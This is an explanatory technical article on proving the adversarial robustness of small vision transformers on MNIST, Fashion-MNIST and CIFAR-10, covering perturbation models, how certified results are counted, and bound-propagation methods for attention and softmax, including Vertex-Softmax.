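# Certified robustness of small vision transformers

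## What does it mean to certify a small vision transformer?

A vision transformer (ViT) is an image classifier that cuts an image into square patches, turns each patch into a vector called a token, and combines information across tokens using a mechanism called attention. As with other neural networks, a ViT's classification can change when someone alters the pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice. Certifying a ViT on an image means proving that no alteration within a stated limit changes a correct classification. The proof applies only to that network, image and limit, so researchers repeat the attempt on many test images and count the successes.

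Most of this work uses three public image datasets with ten classes each. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits at 28 by 28 pixels, Fashion-MNIST contains images of clothing in the same format, and CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs at 32 by 32 pixels.

### From pixels to class scores

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer by applying the transformer, by then the standard architecture for language, to images with as few changes as possible. Image patches take the place of words. An image of $H$ by $W$ pixels, cut into patches of $P$ by $P$, gives $HW/P^2$ tokens.

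An MNIST digit cut into patches of 7 by 7 pixels gives $28 \cdot 28 / 49 = 16$ tokens. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) uses this division. One of its networks, for example, has a single layer, tokens of 32 numbers each, and four attention heads, which are copies of the attention mechanism that run side by side with different weights.

The network first multiplies the 49 pixel values of a patch by a trained matrix to get the 32 numbers of the token, a step called linear embedding. In the original design, it then adds a trained vector for the patch's position, because otherwise a stroke in the top left corner would yield the same token as the same stroke at the bottom right. Dosovitskiy and colleagues also add a token that belongs to no patch and whose final state feeds the classifier. The example network uses only its 16 patch tokens.

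Attention comes next. Within each head, three trained linear maps turn every token into a query, a key and a value. The attention score between tokens $i$ and $j$ is the scaled product of the query of $i$ and the key of $j$, and the softmax function turns the 16 scores of token $i$ into 16 positive weights that sum to one:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{\langle Q_i, K_j \rangle}{\sqrt{d_h}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{r=1}^{16} e^{s_{ir}}}$$

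Here $d_h$ is the length of the query and key vectors. If one score is one unit higher than another, its weight is about 2.7 times as large. The weights sum to one, so raising one token's weight lowers the total weight of the rest. Token $i$ then receives the weighted sum of all the values, $\sum_j a_{ij} V_j$. The network combines the results of the four heads and adds the combined result to the token's previous vector.

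One head computes $16 \cdot 16 = 256$ scores, so the four heads compute 1,024. After this single step, every token can depend on every pixel of the digit. A convolutional network, the older standard for images, mixes only neighbouring pixels in its early layers.

After attention, each token passes separately through a small two-layer network, the MLP (multilayer perceptron). In the example, the MLP expands the token's 32 numbers to 64, applies a nonlinear function and shrinks the result back to 32. The transformer again adds this result to the token. Attention and the MLP make up one layer of the transformer. The original design also normalises the tokens before attention and before the MLP. A final linear map turns the finished tokens into ten class scores, one for each digit, and the digit with the highest score is the answer.

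### How small is small?

The three ViTs that Dosovitskiy and colleagues built have 12, 24 and 32 layers, with 86 million, 307 million and 632 million parameters. The networks in the certification literature have one to three layers and usually 4 to 64 tokens. The example network has on the order of ten thousand parameters, so even the smallest of the original ViTs is several thousand times larger.

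Some of the networks in this literature are only loosely ViTs. In *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained three MNIST classifiers that use attention over two or four tokens. Each network passes the whole image through a fully connected layer and splits the output into these tokens, rather than making them from patches. Certifying such a network still tests how well a method handles softmax, but it involves far fewer attention scores than certifying a ViT that splits a digit into 16 patches, and no MLP follows the attention.

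### The property

Let $x_0$ be a test image with correct class $c$, and let $f_i(x)$ be the network's score for class $i$ on image $x$. The margin against a rival class $i$ is $f_c(x) - f_i(x)$. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, write the robustness property in its usual form:

$$\min_{i \neq c} \big( f_c(x) - f_i(x) \big) > 0 \quad \text{for every } x \text{ with } \|x - x_0\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

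The condition on the right describes the allowed set, which contains every image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than epsilon, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Other allowed sets are possible, and the choice matters a good deal. With ten classes there are nine margins, and the property holds only if all nine stay positive over the whole set.

The definition uses the correct class, not the class the network predicts. A misclassified image therefore cannot be certified, because the allowed set includes the unaltered image, which has a negative margin.

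The set is too large to check image by image. At an epsilon of 0.02, a pixel can change by up to 5 of the 255 steps in an ordinary grey-scale file. Even a completely black pixel, which can only get brighter, has six permitted values, so 784 such pixels allow $6^{784}$ combinations, a number with more than 600 digits.

### Failed attacks and proofs

The usual way to test robustness is to attack the network. An attack such as PGD (projected gradient descent) starts from the image and follows the network's gradient towards a smaller margin while staying inside the allowed set. If it reaches an image with a negative margin, the property is false, and anyone can check the counterexample by running the network on it. If the attack finds no such image, the property may be true, or the search may have missed a counterexample.

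For each rival class, a verifier computes a guaranteed lower bound on the smallest margin anywhere in the allowed set, usually by passing bounds through the network layer by layer. If the lower bound is positive for every rival class, the image is certified. If any is negative, the result is inconclusive, because the bound may be too loose.

Suppose the smallest margin in the allowed set is 0.4. An attack might find an input with a margin of 0.9, and a crude verifier might return a lower bound of −1.5. These results show only that the smallest margin is between −1.5 and 0.9, so it could still be negative. A better verifier that returns 0.1 proves that it is positive, even though 0.1 is also an underestimate. Much of the research on certifying transformers aims to raise this lower bound.

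In *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, the first work to verify transformers, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) point out that computing the smallest margin exactly is NP-hard even for simple networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size. They therefore compute a lower bound on the margin, which can be done quickly, and most later work has done the same.

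### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property. It is complete if, given enough time, it always finds either a proof or a counterexample. A sound but incomplete verifier can also return "unknown".

Soundness is essential in certification, and the scoring of the field's annual competition reflects this. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026), written by the organisers, defines an instance as a network, a property and a time limit. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, and an unknown or a timeout earns nothing. A wrong result loses 150 points, as many as fifteen correct results earn.

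Completeness is desirable but not essential, and it remains a distant prospect for ViTs. If a network's only nonlinear parts are ReLU units, a verifier can treat each unit's negative and positive ranges as separate cases. The unit is exactly linear in each case, and the number of cases is finite, though possibly enormous. Splitting does not make the exponentials, products and divisions in attention exactly linear, however finely a verifier divides their ranges. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi note that exact methods can give complete answers on small instances but do not scale to ordinary softmax attention. In practice, researchers set a time limit, such as the 300 seconds per instance used by Shi and colleagues (2024), and count any instance still unresolved at the end as not verified.

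The proofs of soundness also assume exact arithmetic, while the software mostly rounds its numbers. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi acknowledge this about their own tables. For one Fashion-MNIST network, they checked that no certified margin was below 0.0001, where rounding would be an obvious worry. This is reassuring for that network, but it is not a proof that accounts for every rounding error.

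Attacks provide an independent check on a verifier's soundness. The attack upper bound is the number of test cases in which an attack found no counterexample, and no sound verifier can exceed it. Shi and colleagues (2024) used this bound to identify an invalid result. For one MNIST network without attention, earlier work had reported 96 verified images out of 100, but PGD found counterexamples for all but 92, so at least four of the 96 had counterexamples. A verifier that stays below the bound may still be unsound, and a weak attack leaves the bound too high to reveal many errors.

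### Three ways to count

Once the proofs are in, someone has to turn them into a percentage, and the literature does this in three ways.

*Certified accuracy* is the share of all test images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi report it for their networks with an MLP, using the first 100 evaluation images for each training run. Wei and colleagues use the first 500 test images and also report ordinary accuracy. Samples this small give imprecise estimates. With 100 images and a true rate near one half, the standard error is about five percentage points.

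The *certified rate among correctly classified images* excludes misclassified images from the denominator. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi switch to this measure for their simpler networks, which have only attention and a linear classifier, and warn that the two sets of figures are not comparable. Their ten-class MNIST network of this kind classifies 87.5% of images correctly, so a certified rate of 100% would correspond to a certified accuracy of 87.5%.

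*Verified instances* are proofs within a selected set of cases. For their CIFAR-10 networks, Shi and colleagues (2024) removed every case that CROWN, a fast method for computing bounds, could already prove and every case that PGD could break, then kept at most 100 of the rest. For one single-layer ViT, only 67 cases were left. This selection is useful for comparing verifiers, because cases that all of them or none of them can solve don't distinguish them. But CROWN scores zero on such a set by construction, and the result no longer measures the network's robustness.

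Suppose a network classifies 90 of 100 images correctly. An attack changes its prediction on 15 of those 90, so at most 75 can be certified. A fast verifier proves 40 of the 75 robust, and a slower, stronger one proves 14 of the remaining 35, leaving 21 undecided. The network's clean accuracy is therefore 90%, its accuracy under attack is 75%, and its certified accuracy is 54%.

| Measure | Proofs counted | Images in the denominator | Result |
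|---|---|---|---|
| Certified accuracy | 54 | 100 | 54% |
| Certified rate among correctly classified images | 54 | 90 | 60% |
| Verified instances after filtering | 14 | 35 | 40% |

Readers can convert the first two figures into each other if they know the ordinary accuracy on the same images, since 60% of 90% is 54%. They cannot convert the 40% figure into either one unless the researchers also report how many easy cases they removed.

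The filtered figure can even rank two networks in the wrong order. Suppose a second network has the same 90 correct answers and the same 15 successful attacks, but is trained so that the fast verifier proves 70 of the remaining 75 images. The slow verifier then proves one of the five hard cases left. This network has a certified accuracy of 71%, compared with 54% for the first, yet its share of verified instances is 20%, half that of the first.

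## Which changes to an image do the certificates cover?

A network that provably withstands one kind of change to an image can fail under another. A perturbation model is the set of changes that a certificate covers, and researchers work mainly with four kinds.

### Four perturbation models

**Each pixel's value changes by at most epsilon.** This is the ℓ∞ model used in the robustness property above. All the pixels may change at once, so the certificate covers any faint pattern spread over the whole image, but it doesn't cover a single pixel that turns from black to white.

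**A few pixels change freely.** In the ℓ0 model, an attacker can change up to $t$ pixels anywhere in the image to any values, but must leave the rest alone. A certificate therefore covers specks and dead sensor pixels of any brightness, as long as they affect no more than $t$ pixels in total.

**One patch or token changes by a bounded amount.** This model is common in work on language, where a token usually stands for a word. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, select a set $D$ of words in a sentence and let the vector $X_d$ of each selected word move by at most epsilon in a chosen norm:

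$$\|X'_d - X_d\|_p \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every } d \in D$$

For an image, $D$ could contain a single patch. Epsilon would then measure distance between token vectors, so it would not be comparable with a pixel epsilon. A study could also limit changes to the pixels inside the patch directly, and epsilon would then keep its usual meaning.

**A contiguous region of the image can change to anything.** The standard example is a sticker on a road sign. In *PatchCensor*, Huang, Ma and Li (2023) consider this threat more realistic than faint noise over a whole image, because cameras can miss small changes, printers reproduce them badly and an attacker can rarely alter the whole background. They test regions from 0.4% to 25% of the image. A 7 by 7 pixel patch covers 6.25% of an MNIST image. This threat model limits only the size of the region, so a certificate also covers natural obstructions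 of that size.

Some of these certificates imply others. A whole-image certificate at an epsilon of 0.02 also covers every change of up to 0.02 per pixel within one patch. An ℓ0 certificate for $t$ pixels also covers replacing any region of at most $t$ pixels. Neither implication holds in reverse, and neither a whole-image certificate nor an ℓ0 certificate implies the other.

### What the ViT studies have tested

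The bound-propagation studies of ViTs use the whole-image model. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi use it for all their image networks, Shi and colleagues (2024) for their CIFAR-10 ViTs, and Wei and colleagues for their small attention networks. *STR-Cert* (Shao, Fesser and Kwiatkowska, 2024) uses it for a ViT that reads text in photographs. None of the four studies reports a test that perturbs a single patch, and no other bound-propagation study of a ViT appears to include one.

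The verifiers would need little modification. Shao and colleagues define the allowed set by a separate interval for each pixel, so setting epsilon to zero outside one patch would give the single-patch model. A replaced region also fits this format if its position is fixed, since the pixels inside range from 0 to 1 and the rest stay constant. A 7 by 7 region has 22 · 22 = 484 possible positions in an MNIST image, so a full certificate would need 484 such proofs. That number is manageable, but the intervals are so wide that the bounds would probably be useless. Certified defences against arbitrary patches mostly rely on other methods, as do certificates for the ℓ2 norm.

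Some work on attacks studies changes to single patches, though the two results described here are not certificates. In *Patch-Fool* (2022), Fu and colleagues introduced a "mild" version of their attack that limits the ℓ2 or ℓ∞ size of the change within a patch. In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (2021), Gu, Tresp and Qin found that attention can help a ViT ignore patches with natural corruption.

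### How large is epsilon?

One of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file is about 0.0039 on the scale from 0 to 1, so an epsilon of 0.02 is 5.1 steps.

| Epsilon | Steps of 1/255 | Whole steps allowed | Used for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0039 | 1 | 1 | CIFAR-10 ViTs of Shi and colleagues |
| 0.005 | 1.3 | 1 | Greyscale CIFAR-10, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi |
| 0.01 | 2.6 | 2 | Fashion-MNIST and greyscale CIFAR-10, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi |
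| 0.02 | 5.1 | 5 | MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi |
| 0.03 | 7.7 | 7 | MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi |
| 0.05 | 12.8 | 12 | MNIST with only the digits 0 and 1, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi |

A change of one step is practically invisible. At 0.02 the worst pattern looks like faint grain, which a viewer might notice on a flat surface but would probably miss in a photograph. At 0.05 the grain is easier to see against the black background of a digit, but the digit is still easy to read. These descriptions are rough, because visibility also depends on the screen and the pattern.

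The CIFAR-10 values are small for a practical reason. Shi and colleagues trained their networks on images attacked at an epsilon of 1/255, the same value they later used for verification. They note that networks trained without such attacks are so easy to fool that they can be verified only at a much smaller epsilon.

### From pixels to tokens

Each coordinate of a token is a weighted sum of the patch's pixels plus a constant. If pixel $k$ has weight $w_k$ and changes by $\delta_k$, the coordinate changes by $\sum_k w_k \delta_k$. The sum is largest when every pixel moves by the full epsilon in the direction given by the sign of its weight:

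$$\max_{|\delta_k| \le \epsilon} \Big| \sum_k w_k \delta_k \Big| = \epsilon \sum_k |w_k|$$

Suppose a coordinate is a weighted sum of the 49 pixels in a 7 by 7 patch, and each weight is either 0.1 or -0.1. If each pixel can change by at most an epsilon of 0.02, the coordinate can change by up to 0.02 · 49 · 0.1 = 0.098. If each pixel instead moves up or down by 0.02 at random, the typical change is 0.02 · 0.1 · √49 = 0.014. The worst pattern has seven times the effect of typical noise, so a network that tolerates random noise may still fail under attack.

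The figure of 0.098 does not account for the limits of the pixel scale. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi keep every altered pixel between 0 and 1, so a black pixel can only get brighter. If the patch is completely black and 25 of its weights are positive, the coordinate can rise by 0.050 or fall by 0.048. This roughly halves the coordinate's range, and much of an MNIST image is black.

The embedding step does not loosen the bound on a single coordinate. Shao and colleagues treat it as a convolution whose window covers one patch and then jumps to the next, a linear operation that a verifier can handle exactly. The position vector is a constant, so it shifts both ends of the range equally.

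Each of a token's 32 coordinates generally reaches its extreme under a different pattern of pixel changes, so a verifier that keeps only a separate range for each coordinate includes tokens that no permitted image can produce. This can make its bounds loose. CROWN reduces the looseness by keeping bounds that are linear functions of the pixels.

The same weights show how differently the four models act on the tokens of an MNIST digit with 16 patches:

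| Allowed change | Tokens changed before attention | Largest shift of one coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Every pixel in the image, by up to 0.02 | 16 | 0.098 |
| One pixel, freely | 1 | 0.1 |
| Every pixel in one patch, by up to 0.02 | 1 | 0.098 |
| One whole patch, replaced by anything | 1 | 4.9 |

Changing one pixel freely can shift a coordinate slightly more than changing all 49 pixels by 0.02. The figure of 4.9 is an extreme case in which every pixel starts at whichever end of the scale lets its value change the most. A replaced region that doesn't line up with the patch grid can change up to four tokens.

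### From one patch to every token

If only patch $p$ changes, its token has a new query, key and value, while those of the other 15 tokens stay the same. In each attention head, the new query affects the 16 scores in row $p$ and the new key affects 15 more in column $p$. That makes 31 of the 256 scores, or 124 of 1,024 across four heads.

The other tokens change nonetheless. Let $a$ be the weight that another token $i$ gives to patch $p$, and let $M_i$ be the average of the other 15 values, weighted by the attention that token $i$ gives them. The head's output for token $i$ is

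$$O_i = a V_p + (1-a) M_i$$

The change to the patch leaves $M_i$ untouched, because the scores behind it stay the same and softmax preserves their relative weights. If the patch's value becomes $V'_p$ and its weight becomes $a'$, the output changes by

$$O'_i - O_i = a'(V'_p - V_p) + (a' - a)(V_p - M_i)$$

The first term comes from the patch's new content and the second from the change in how much attention the patch receives. Softmax weights are never exactly zero, so every token takes in some of the new content. All 16 tokens are therefore different after one layer, unless the two terms cancel. In a second layer, all 256 attention scores in each head can change.

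The first term is often small. If token $i$ spreads its attention evenly, $a'$ is about 1/16, and a shift of 0.1 in the patch's value moves the output by about 0.006. The second term can be larger. If the weight doubles from 1/16 to 1/8 and $V_p$ differs from $M_i$ by 1 in some coordinate, that coordinate of the output moves by about 0.06.

A recent theoretical result suggests that single-patch certificates could be much easier to compute at this first layer. In *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, Ataei (2026) studies one attention head whose tokens may each vary within a ball or a box, or stay fixed. When the query is fixed, a polynomial-time algorithm can find the exact worst case of a linear function of the head's output. When the query varies and the tokens lie in boxes, the problem is NP-hard with as few as two tokens. In the first layer, 15 of the 16 queries are fixed if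 one patch changes, whereas all 16 vary under the whole-image model.

Ataei tested the theory on GPT-2, a language model, not on images. Applying it to a ViT would still give a somewhat loose bound, because the worst cases for different tokens and heads may need different pixel changes, so adding them up can overstate the damage any one image does.

### Linear bounds for a few free pixels

The ℓ0 model causes a different difficulty because its allowed set is not convex. A set is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. If an image has two black pixels, (0, 0), and either one can change but not both, the images (1, 0) and (0, 1) are allowed. Their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), is not, because both pixels have changed.

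Verifiers based on linear bounds usually work with boxes, and the smallest box that contains this set is the full range of every pixel. That box contains every possible image, including images of all the other classes, so certification will fail.

Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks*, describe the convex hull of the set, which is the smallest convex set that contains it. For each pixel $i$ of an altered image $y$, let $\delta_i(y)$ be the distance the pixel has moved, as a fraction of the furthest it could move in that direction. A pixel that rises from 0.2 to 0.6 has used half of its available 0.8, so its fraction is 0.5. The hull consists of all images with pixel values in the permitted range and

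$$\sum_i \delta_i(y) \le t$$

The midpoint (0.5, 0.5) satisfies this condition for $t = 1$, since 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

A linear function has the same minimum over a set as over its convex hull, so using the hull does not loosen the bound at this step. The minimum is also easy to compute. For each pixel, the verifier finds the largest reduction that changing the pixel could cause, then adds up the $t$ largest reductions.

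Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen give an example in which a linear function of three inputs has the value 3.95 at the original point. Each input ranges from −1 to 1, and two of them may change. The three inputs can reduce the function by up to 1.4, 3 and 11.55. The two largest reductions give a lower bound of 3.95 − 3 − 11.55 = −10.6, whereas the box, which lets all three inputs change, gives −12. If the verifier drops the range limits and keeps only the condition on the sum, the bound falls to 3.95 − 2 · 11.55 = −19.15. With many pixels, the set defined by the sum condition alone has almost the same volume as the hull but gives much worse bounds.

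Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen tested the method on fully connected and convolutional networks for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, but not on transformers. With only one free pixel, bound propagation alone certified 94 of the 97 robust images among the first 100 test images for a fully connected MNIST network, but none of the 94 for the largest convolutional MNIST network. It certified none for either Fashion-MNIST network or the CIFAR-10 network, although a complete verifier showed that 61 to 83 images per network were robust.

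The method is more useful inside a complete verifier. If any three pixels of an MNIST image can change, there are about 80 million possible sets of three, too many to check one by one. The verifier CoVerD covers all these sets with larger groups of up to 200 pixels and splits any group it cannot certify. The new bounds made CoVerD 1.24 to 7.07 times as fast on its hardest benchmarks.

In principle, the calculation could also work for a ViT, because it needs only a linear lower bound in terms of the pixels, regardless of the network. But the results for convolutional networks are not encouraging. The changed pixel could be anywhere in the image, so the verifier must allow for a change in any of the 16 patches. In the example with weights of 0.1, every token coordinate then has a range of up to 0.1 in either direction, about as wide as when all the pixels move by 0.02.

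## How does a verifier bound the output of a vision transformer?

A vision transformer is a long sequence of simple operations: weighted sums, products, exponentials, divisions and ReLUs. A verifier bounds each one and combines the results into a lower bound on the margin. It can handle weighted sums without losing precision if it tracks how the quantities in them depend on one another, but it loses some precision on almost every other operation.

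### Embedding and the linear maps

Like the embedding, the maps to queries, keys and values are linear, so in the first layer each query coordinate is still a weighted sum of pixels plus a constant. Verifiers differ in how much of this relationship to the pixels they store.

Interval bound propagation (IBP) stores only a lower and an upper limit for each neuron. Suppose two pixels $p_1$ and $p_2$ can each vary between −1 and 1, and two neurons compute $p_1 + p_2$ and $p_1 - p_2$. Each neuron ranges from −2 to 2. If the next layer adds them, IBP returns a range from −4 to 4, although the sum is $2p_1$, which only ranges from −2 to 2.

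CROWN avoids this loss by working backwards. It starts with the margin as a linear function of the last layer's neurons, replaces each neuron with its formula in terms of the layer before, and continues until only pixels remain. In the example, $p_2$ cancels and the range is exact. A nonlinear neuron has no linear formula, so CROWN encloses it between two linear functions. It substitutes the lower one where the neuron's coefficient is positive and the upper one where it is negative, which keeps the result a valid lower bound. Shi and colleagues (2024) write the last step as

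$$m(x) \;\ge\; A_0 x + b \;\ge\; A_0 x_0 - \epsilon \|A_0\|_1 + b$$

where $m$ is the margin, $A_0$ holds one coefficient per pixel, $b$ is a constant and $\|A_0\|_1$ is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. If that sum is 60 and the linear function equals 1.5 at the original image, the bound at an epsilon of 0.02 is 1.5 − 1.2 = 0.3.

CROWN needs the range of a nonlinear function's input to enclose the function tightly. It computes this range with a separate backward pass that treats the input as the network's output, so a single certificate takes many passes.

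With zonotopes, the verifier tracks the dependence between neurons as it moves forward through the network. It writes every quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared symbols $\delta_1, \delta_2, \ldots$, each between −1 and 1. The two neurons above become $\delta_1 + \delta_2$ and $\delta_1 - \delta_2$, and their sum is $2\delta_1$, which is again exact. At a nonlinear step, the verifier usually needs a new symbol for the approximation error, as the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains. The new symbols are independent of all earlier ones, so the errors they represent cannot cancel against earlier terms.

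*Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues) used zonotopes to verify networks with ReLU, tanh and sigmoid units. *Fast and precise certification of transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea to softmax and to products of two varying quantities. Its verifier, DeepT, also handles changes limited in the ℓ1 or ℓ2 norm, which an ordinary zonotope fits poorly. DeepT certified average radii 28 times as large as those of the best earlier method.

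IBP ignores the dependence between intermediate values, which makes its bounds very loose in a transformer. Shi and colleagues (2020) compared IBP with their own linear bounds on transformers that classify Yelp reviews, letting each coordinate of one word's vector change by up to epsilon. For a one-layer transformer, the largest epsilon they could certify averaged 0.043 with linear bounds and 0.00031 with IBP, a factor of about 140. With three layers, the averages were 0.006 and 0.0000000007, a factor of roughly eight million. They used only ten test sentences, but a gap this large does not depend on the sample.

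### Query-key products

An attention score is a sum of products in which both factors vary with the image. If the example network's four heads divide a token's 32 numbers evenly, each score sums eight products, so the 1,024 scores involve 8,192 products in total.

Take a product $xy$ with $x$ between $l_x$ and $u_x$ and $y$ between $l_y$ and $u_y$. Neither $x - l_x$ nor $y - l_y$ can be negative, so $(x - l_x)(y - l_y) \ge 0$. Multiplying this out gives a plane that lies below the curved surface $xy$. The same argument with the other ends of the ranges gives a second plane below and two above:

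$$xy \ge l_y x + l_x y - l_x l_y, \qquad xy \ge u_y x + u_x y - u_x u_y$$

$$xy \le u_y x + l_x y - l_x u_y, \qquad xy \le l_y x + u_x y - u_x l_y$$

Shi and colleagues (2020) proved that no other valid plane leaves less volume between itself and the surface than these do. The two lower planes leave equal volumes, as do the two upper planes, and the researchers simply used the left-hand plane of each pair.

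The tie disappears when the factors depend on the same pixels. Suppose a pixel change $\delta$ between −1 and 1 moves a query coordinate to $2 + 0.1\delta$ and a key coordinate to $3 - 0.2\delta$. The key falls as the query rises, so their product varies less than it would if the two coordinates varied independently over the same ranges.

| Method | Range of the product |
|---|---|
| True range | 5.88 to 6.08 |
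| IBP | 5.32 to 6.72 |
| Zonotope | 5.88 to 6.12 |
| CROWN with the left-hand planes | 5.88 to 6.08 |
| CROWN with the right-hand planes | 5.88 to 6.16 |

IBP multiplies the extremes of the query and key as if they could occur together. The zonotope multiplies their two expressions, which gives $6 - 0.1\delta - 0.02\delta^2$, and must then replace the squared term with a new symbol. *Learning from Uncertain Data* (2024) notes that addition is exact for zonotopes but multiplication is not. In CROWN, the left-hand upper plane is exact here, while the right-hand one overshoots by 0.08. The right-hand plane could be the better choice for some other margin if the query fell and the key rose by the same amounts relative to their ranges.

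Sometimes neither plane gives a tight bound on its own. If $x$ and $y$ both range from −1 to 1, the lower planes are $-x-y-1$ and $x+y-1$. Each falls to −3 at one corner, although the product never goes below −1. IBP is a cruder method, but it gives a lower bound of −1, so CROWN with a fixed plane does worse than IBP on this product. The average of the two planes is the constant −1, which is the product's exact minimum.

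Shi and colleagues (2024) therefore give each product an adjustable mixture of the planes:

$$xy \ge \alpha\,(l_y x + l_x y - l_x l_y) + (1-\alpha)(u_y x + u_x y - u_x u_y), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

A separate parameter mixes the upper planes in the same way. A weighted average of two valid lower bounds is also a valid lower bound, so every setting of $\alpha$ is sound. The verifier can therefore tune the settings for each image by following the gradient of the final margin bound, and it can stop at any step. CROWN with this tuning is called alpha-CROWN. Liu and colleagues get the same family of planes by writing the better of two planes as a ReLU expression. They certify larger changes than the fixed planes allow, but they tested the method only on text.

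### Softmax

The scores next pass through softmax, which Shi and colleagues (2020) split into an exponential for each score, a sum, a reciprocal and a product. The exponential curves upwards, so the straight line between its end points is an upper bound and any tangent is a lower bound. The reciprocal also curves upwards for positive inputs, so the same bounds work. They bound the product with the planes described earlier.

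The tangents must give a positive lower bound on the sum of exponentials, because the sum ends up in a denominator. If a score ranges from −2 to 2, the tangent at the midpoint is $1 + s$, which is −1 at the left end. The lower bound on the sum might then reach zero, and its reciprocal would have no upper limit. To prevent this, Shi and colleagues (2020) move the tangent point left, to −1.01 in this case. The tangent then stays positive, but at a score of 2 it is about 1.5, while the exponential is 7.4. Wide score ranges therefore loosen the bounds even before the errors of the separate steps accumulate.

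Wei and colleagues replace the straight lines with curved bounds. Their tightest versions rest on the logarithm of the sum of exponentials, a function that is known to be convex. For the first of $K$ weights, one of their lower bounds is

$$a_1 \;\ge\; \frac{e^{s_1}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \mathrm{chord}_j(s_j)}$$

where $\mathrm{chord}_j$ is the straight line above the exponential of score $j$. They proved that their log-sum-exp upper bound is never looser than the linear one. For the lower bound they have a proof only with two scores, though with more it was usually tighter in their numerical tests. Curved bounds suit a convex optimiser, which is slower than CROWN's substitution of linear functions.

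All these methods bound the individual weights first and consider what the network does with them afterwards. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi reverse the order. By the time CROWN's backward pass reaches a row of attention weights, the margin depends on that row through a weighted sum with known coefficients $c_1, \ldots, c_K$. They minimise that sum directly, with each score anywhere in its interval $[\ell_j, u_j]$:

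$$\min_{\ell_j \le s_j \le u_j} \; \frac{\sum_j c_j e^{s_j}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The minimum has a simple form, and the proof takes two steps. Write $y_j = e^{s_j}$ and hold every $y_j$ fixed except $y_i$. The expression becomes $(c_i y_i + A)/(y_i + D)$, where $A$ and $D$ collect the fixed terms. Its derivative is

$$\frac{c_i D - A}{(y_i + D)^2}$$

The numerator does not contain $y_i$, so the expression only rises, only falls or stays constant as $y_i$ increases. One end of the interval therefore gives a value at least as low as any point inside it. If we start from a minimum and move each score in turn to that end of its interval, we reach a corner of the box that is also a minimum. With 16 tokens, the box has $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ corners.

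The second step removes nearly all of them. Let $\rho$ be the minimum value. No choice of scores gives a value below $\rho$, so the sum $\sum_j (c_j - \rho) y_j$ is never negative, and it is zero at the minimum. The scores that attain the minimum therefore also minimise this sum, in which each token has its own separate term. A token's term is smallest when its score is as high as possible if its coefficient is below $\rho$, and as low as possible if its coefficient is above $\rho$. If the coefficient is exactly $\rho$, either extreme works.

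The verifier can find the minimum without knowing $\rho$ in advance. It sorts the tokens by coefficient, and the minimum must then have high scores up to some point in the list and low scores after it. This leaves $K + 1$ candidates to check, or 17 for 16 tokens. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi call this procedure Vertex-Softmax. Its running time grows as $K \log K$ because sorting is the slowest step.

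Take three scores, each between −0.5 and 0.5, with coefficients 1, 0 and −1. Softmax gives a token its smallest weight when its own score is −0.5 and the other two are 0.5, and its largest weight in the opposite case:

$$\frac{e^{-0.5}}{e^{-0.5} + 2e^{0.5}} = 0.155, \qquad \frac{e^{0.5}}{e^{0.5} + 2e^{-0.5}} = 0.576$$

A verifier that treats these intervals separately subtracts the largest possible third weight from the smallest possible first weight and gets 0.155 − 0.576 = −0.421. No scores can produce that combination, because the smallest first weight requires a middle score of 0.5 and the largest third weight requires a middle score of −0.5.

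Vertex-Softmax checks four candidates, raising the token with the lowest coefficient first:

| Tokens with a score of 0.5 | Tokens with a score of −0.5 | Value |
|---|---|---|
| None | All three | 0 |
| Third | First and second | −0.364 |
| Second and third | First | −0.267 |
| All three | None | 0 |

The exact minimum is −0.364. If the rest of the margin contributes 0.4, separate intervals give a lower bound of −0.021 on the margin, so the verifier cannot decide whether the image is robust. The exact minimum raises the bound to 0.036, which is positive, so the verifier certifies the image.

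The separate intervals in this comparison are already fairly tight. A cruder verifier would bound the numerator and denominator of softmax independently, which allows weights from 0.123 to 0.906 and gives a bound of −0.783. Wei and colleagues avoid this by dividing through by the numerator, so that each weight depends only on differences between scores. They also credit DeepT with enforcing the rule that the weights sum to one, which earlier linear bounds left out. The rule would not help in this example, because the impossible combination still sums to one when the middle weight is 0.269.

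Zonotopes offer another way to keep the weights linked. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) expresses all the softmax outputs as polynomials in the same symbols, so subtracting one output from another preserves their tendency to move in opposite directions. DeepT provided a sound treatment of softmax for whole sets of inputs in 2021, although the 2026 paper describes the literature as having no earlier treatment of this kind.

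Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi also prove that no sound method can improve on their bound using only the coefficients and the score intervals. Some point in the box attains the minimum, so any higher bound would be false there. A tighter bound requires more information about the scores. If the three scores in the example always rose and fell together, the weights would stay at one third each and the true contribution would be 0, but a box cannot represent that dependence.

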